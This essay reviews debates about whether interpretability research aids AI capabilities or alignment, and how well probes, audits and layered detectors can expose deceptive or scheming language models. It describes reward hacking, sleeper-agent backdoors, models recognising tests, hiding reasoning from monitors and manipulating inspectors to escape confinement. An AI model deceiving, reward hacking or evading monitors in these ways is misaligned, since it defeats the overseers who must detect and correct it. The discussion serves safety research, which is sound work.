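In the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one commenter argued that most insights will end up serving capabilities research, because it is easier and employs far more people. Another replied that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add almost nothing, while a workable approach to a problem that nobody can solve may be hugely valuable. The reply seems the better argument for ordinary findings because, in terms of the invented example, a large field with plenty of other ideas gets a speed-up factor close to 1 from any single insight. The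 reply is less reassuring about a rare, fundamental discovery, which is the case that worried Hobbhahn and Chan.

The pessimistic commenter's remedy was to study models' values and other topics directly relevant to alignment, rather than networks in general. Someone objected that broad research is more likely to reveal problems nobody knew to look for. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have recently shifted their priorities partly towards the targeted approach.

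### Interpretability that improves models

By 2025 the list of benefits to capabilities had grown. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts (2025) defends the field against the charge that it never improves anything. He cites Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a new way of tracing a network's decisions to find an image classifier that was then the best available. He also cites H3, and studies of attention that led to better transformers.

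Positional encoding, the way a transformer represents the order of its tokens, is the example most relevant to Chan's reply. According to Potts, researchers studied what transformers had learned, identified the limits of the original method and found replacements that helped make today's very long inputs possible. If Potts is right, interpretability research did help improve the leading models.

Whether this research counts as interpretability depends on the definition. Potts calls it interpretability only "in a broad sense", and much of the work on attention involved informal analysis and intuition. People who restrict the term to reverse-engineering circuits could accept all of Potts's history and still agree with Chan. Hobbhahn can't easily do so, because his definition includes the general science of deep learning. This broad definition lets him count more benefits to alignment, but it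 also includes the research with the best record of improving capabilities.

Potts was much less impressed by the record on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. Potts saw no success story for interpretability in safety, which is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if Hobbhahn's thesis were right. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a little later, is a reasonable candidate for such a success.

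Potts also advised the field to produce more concrete improvements to models and to diversify away from safety. Nanda had worried about something similar in 2023, when he wrote that he would be sad if making models better brought the highest status in the field.

In 2026 the same project often served both alignment and capabilities. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a signal inside models that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company, which sells interpretability tools, built probes that detect the signal as the model runs. Catching cheating is useful for alignment, and also for capabilities, because a model that gets its rewards by cheating is under less pressure to learn the task.

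Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models along with their training data, described another project in September 2026. In it, Goodfire predicted how a stage of training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted changes to individual training examples and tested fixes that kept the broader gains in capability. This is close to the faster iteration that Hobbhahn and Chan foresaw. Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. A developer who can predict how training examples will change a model can use that skill to remove faults or add abilities.

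None of this shows that interpretability has made a leading model of 2026 more capable. Outsiders would struggle to tell if it had, because the leading companies keep most of their designs and training methods secret.

Using interpretability tools in training might also damage the tools. Hobbhahn and Chan wanted to keep some of the best tests for deception unpublished, because developers might train models to pass the published ones and the models would remain deceptive in ways those tests did not cover. Nanda thought it was important to try using interpretability in training, partly to learn whether this would break the techniques and make the failures more subtle. If it does, training could improve a model's performance but leave developers with a probe that no longer works.

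### Keeping the research closed

Soares has made a more detailed case for secrecy. He supported interpretability research, guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and accepted that secrecy would slow the field's growth. But he expected that a field successful enough to matter would find serious capability improvements before it solved alignment, so it would have to start keeping its work secret before it found them. He thought it was much more urgent to stop people publishing capabilities research itself.

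Kross, another writer on alignment, imagined a sealed interpretability laboratory to show how hard it would be to help alignment without also helping capabilities. If the laboratory releases nothing, it helps nobody else align a model. If it shares its results only with the leading companies, they will probably use them to build stronger models, and if it publishes, everyone can. Kross overstates the dilemma, because a company might use a result for both purposes and gain more in alignment than in capabilities. Still, the example shows that secrecy helps only if the people who receive the results would use them differently from everyone else.

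The arrangements of 2026 only partly meet that condition. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire and Hobbhahn's Apollo Research would be among the outside groups evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They are to work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest and on when they may publish. This restricts what outsiders learn, but it doesn't keep the findings from OpenAI, which builds the models. The same month, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI's interest evidently had a lot to do with safety,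 but a purchase would have given one of the main developers of more capable AI control over Goodfire's tools, without the promise that Soares wanted from everyone with access to such research.

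## Does seeing inside a model expose one that hides its aims?

Hobbhahn called interpretability the most straightforward defence against deceptive models. Its strength depends on how much white-box access helps an inspector, and on how much that access still helps when the model is capable and hiding its aims.

### The case for the inspector

An interrogator has only a human suspect's answers and manner to go on. Inspecting a neural network gives researchers more evidence, and they don't need the network's cooperation to get it: they can read every activation, rerun the same input under identical conditions, and change a single activation to see how the output changes.

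Behaviour is also weak evidence of whether a model is deceitful. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compared testing a model for deceit through its behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. We may learn something from how they answer, but the method is unreliable. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan, with a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other faults. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei was more cautious in his own forecast. He would bet strongly on a reliable scan within 5 to 10 years, but worried that very powerful AI would arrive first.

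In a 2025 response to Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda summarised a common form of the argument: a sophisticated deceptive AI can tell people whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal "thoughts" seems much harder. One commenter on Nanda's response supported this by arguing that companies work hard on what their chatbots say, so a commercial model may have had a lot of practice at sounding friendly and much less at having friendly-looking activations.

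That difference lasts only while developers don't train on the activations, since training a model against a detector can weaken the detector. Amodei therefore recommends treating interpretability like a hidden exam. He says developers should be very hesitant to train their main models directly on interpretability results. He also says they should avoid consulting those results too often during one training run, since every change they make in response leaks a little information about the exam into the training.

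### Tools that a model has read about

Peter S. Park, commenting on *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, feared that a superintelligent AI would know about every published tool. His broader proposal was to treat an interpretability tool as a channel of information from the model to its inspectors, and to ask how much useful information it yields per bit. The number of bits matters because a superintelligent AI might use the same channel to hack the inspectors' systems or manipulate the inspectors into releasing it. A tool that produces pages of explanation leaves much more room for persuasion than a probe that reports only "honest" or "dishonest".

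Park expected the inspectors to be at a disadvantage if the tool yielded little per bit, the model was highly capable (or the tool helped companies make it so), and the system confining it had weak security. Park wanted researchers to keep good tools in an encrypted or disconnected library, and thought using many poor or public tools might reduce humanity's chances of survival.

As another commenter pointed out, Park and Hobbhahn had different threats in mind, so Park's objection doesn't refute Hobbhahn's main thesis. But it does count against his hope of using interpretability on deceptive models, and it adds some detail to his brief exception for highly capable AIs that want to hide information.

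A model that has read about probes may still be unable to control its activations to evade them, just as a person who has read about brain scanners can't choose which neurons fire. Hobbhahn nevertheless came to take the problem seriously. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast that often covers AI risk, he suggested that training data should exclude research papers and material that would help a model understand its own situation. He said this would not solve the problem but would make the inspectors' methods slightly harder to guess.

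### Segerie's case, and his partial retraction

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in 2023 that auditing a model for deception with interpretability was out of reach. He cited Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels offered any way to deal with deception. Segerie thought the field had reached the second level and was already getting negative results at the fourth.

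He also doubted that inspectors would recognise deception if they saw it. If part of a network responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be able to identify guns. The dangerous properties are high-level abilities, such as hacking or understanding its own situation, and many individually harmless parts may combine to produce them.

A further argument, which Segerie took from Hubinger, is harder to address by improving the tools. A deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may likewise have no plan for seizing it. It might behave well because that is a good general policy whenever someone is in charge, and work out how to seize power only when the opportunity comes. In that case, even an inspector who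 read every activation correctly would find no plan to seize power, because the model would not have made one yet.

Segerie expected that if Google DeepMind ever announced that it had found deception in a model, it would probably have found it by ordinary prompting. In a later review of his essay, he judged this broadly right. The first major demonstrations of deception had come from observing models' behaviour, including one by Apollo Research that used only prompts. But he now considered "out of reach" a little too strong, and proposed the weaker claim that auditing for deception was currently much simpler without interpretability.

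Segerie changed his mind partly because of Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. Simple probes could detect when such a model was about to misbehave, and they generalised surprisingly well. Segerie wanted to know whether they would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. He was less hopeful about sparse autoencoders. He expected that one trained on a sleeper agent's activations, using only text without the trigger, would reveal no sign of the deception.

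### Experiments with planted and provoked deception

Anthropic tested inspectors more directly in an auditing game. According to Amodei, a "red team" deliberately gave a model a fault, several "blue teams" tried to find it, and some of the successful ones made good use of interpretability. Samuel Marks and colleagues, who described the game in 2025, had trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, the automated graders used in training. It went on to do whatever it believed such graders would score highly, including things its own training had never rewarded. Three of the four blue teams found this objective. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, did not.

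This result favours the inspector, but it doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped. The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and searching the data was one way they found the objective. All the teams also had a fault to find, whereas an inspector of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is one and has to decide when to stop looking.

Probes have done well in narrower tests. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Hobbhahn and two colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest responses from the language model Llama-3.3-70B. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in these cases when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. The researchers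 considered probes promising for future monitoring but not yet a robust defence.

Even with a 1% false positive rate, most of the probe's alarms would be false if deception is rare. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is deceptive, which is an invented figure. Among a million responses, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. A developer could still use the probe to decide which responses to check with a slower and more expensive method, but an alarm alone would not justify withdrawing a model.

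A probe also has to add to what a monitor can learn from the model's words. In 2025, Avi Parrack, Carlo Leonardo Attubato and Stefan Heimersheim measured this benefit of white-box access as the difference in score between two kinds of monitor, one that received only the text of an assistant's responses and one that also received a deception probe's reading for each token. They found a weak but encouraging improvement. This is more modest than the 95–99%, and probably a better guide to what a company gains by adding a probe to its existing monitoring.

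Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suppressed the model's recognition of tests, is the best example from a commercial model. The researchers used the model's activations to make a behavioural test harder for it to recognise, and they drew their evidence from its behaviour, not from finding a hidden aim in the activations. This avoids Hubinger's problem that a plot may not yet exist to be found, because a model that believes an opportunity is real has a reason to act on it. But the researchers already suspected that the model was recognising tests, and knew what to look for.

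### Why Nanda expects no method to be highly reliable

Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. By 2025 he thought that no existing line of research would provide them for superintelligent systems. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean about a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He argued that people who distrust behavioural tests were holding those tests to a standard that interpretability could not meet either.

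Some of his reasons concern the tools, which introduce errors and miss things even when a model is not trying to hide anything. Researchers also have no independent record of what happens inside a network to check their explanations against. This matters in practice, because probes, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that intervene on a network can all yield plausible explanations of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

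Other reasons concern the models. Nanda thinks they have some clean structure and a long tail of odd rules of thumb, special cases and half-learned behaviour. He guessed that deception would belong to the clean part, but could not be sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that a particular tool could not read them.

The hardest problem is showing that a model has no deceptive mechanism. Finding one would be informative, but failing to find one shows little unless the inspectors know how much they have missed. Nanda asked whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%. One commenter suggested that anyone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where deception might be. Another agreed in principle but said that no existing explanation covered more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model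 it dealt with. Nanda added that pieces that make sense individually might do something unexpected in combination.

He was not very confident in this forecast, and made an exception for breakthroughs by large numbers of AI researchers. He also did not want to abandon interpretability. A probe that takes little compute can serve as a first filter, and a method that is no more accurate than the others still helps if it fails on different cases. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and boring, and they actually work. But when a commenter mentioned Apollo's results, he said he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations.

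Even a correct reading may not persuade anyone. Another commenter doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince people that the model was deceptive. Hobbhahn told 80,000 Hours that the case for holding back a model has to be extremely strong because commercial pressure is so intense. His first reason for a defender's advantage was that people can act on a finding at once, but a company has much less reason to act on a suspicious pattern of activations than on a record of the model lying.

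### Many detectors instead of one

In the 2025 interview, Hobbhahn said that interpretability "currently doesn't really work" as a defence against scheming in superhuman systems and could not yet be added to the other safeguards. He defines scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. The remark is striking because he had called interpretability the most straightforward defence three years earlier and had recently helped to build one of the better deception probes.

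He proposed using many detectors that work in different ways. One would read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), some would use probes or other interpretability methods, and others would test behaviour. Developers would keep some detectors out of training and use them to check whether the model had merely learned to fool the rest. The model would have to fool all the detectors at once, without knowing what the hidden ones were. This is similar to Amodei's hidden exam, but with several hidden tests instead of one.

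How much this helps depends on whether the detectors fail on the same cases. Suppose each of three detectors misses 30% of deceptive acts. If their failures are independent, only 2.7% of deceptive acts get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all miss the same acts, 30% still get past, and the second and third detectors add nothing. If 15% of deceptive acts get past all three for a shared reason and the remaining failures are independent, the total is about 15.5%, nearly six times as many as in the fully independent case.

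Hobbhahn hoped for detectors whose failures are "anti-correlated" rather than merely independent, so that when one fails another is especially likely to succeed. In the example, the missed cases might then not overlap at all, and the three detectors together would miss nothing. But a deceptive model makes failures more likely to coincide, because it gains most from whatever fools every detector at once. If it can detect that it is being tested, it can behave well in all the behavioural tests and keep signs of deception out of its written reasoning. Interpretability is most valuable here if it still works when the model detects that it is being observed, and the held-out detectors are a way to test whether it does.

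Hobbhahn said that developers were very far from having such a system. He also found the approach unsatisfying and called it "spray-and-pray", because each layer might reduce the risk but nobody could say by how much. He would rather have a science of scheming that could predict, from a company's plan for training a model, whether the training will favour deception. This would still be "interpretability" in the broad sense he used in 2022, since it involves studying how networks learn, but its purpose would be to prevent deceptive aims instead of looking for them afterwards.

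### The position in late 2026

Hobbhahn had warned in the interview that time for studying scheming was running out. He estimated that about 90% of models' written reasoning was still mostly interpretable, but expected later models to reason more without writing it down and to get better at guessing their testers' intentions. In September 2026 he testified at *Rogue AI* (2026), a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing on attacks by AI agents. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) says the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading and urges action before models learn to hide deception.

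He contrasted this with the growth in what models can do. Anthropic asked Claude to speed up the code for training a small model, and Claude made it 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Apollo's priorities have changed along with his views. Its website now groups its work under science, monitoring and governance. The science is the study of scheming, and interpretability has no heading of its own.

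The following month METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. Anthropic has one of the largest interpretability teams in the industry, so the review gives little support for an inspector's advantage in practice. METR also saw examples left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.
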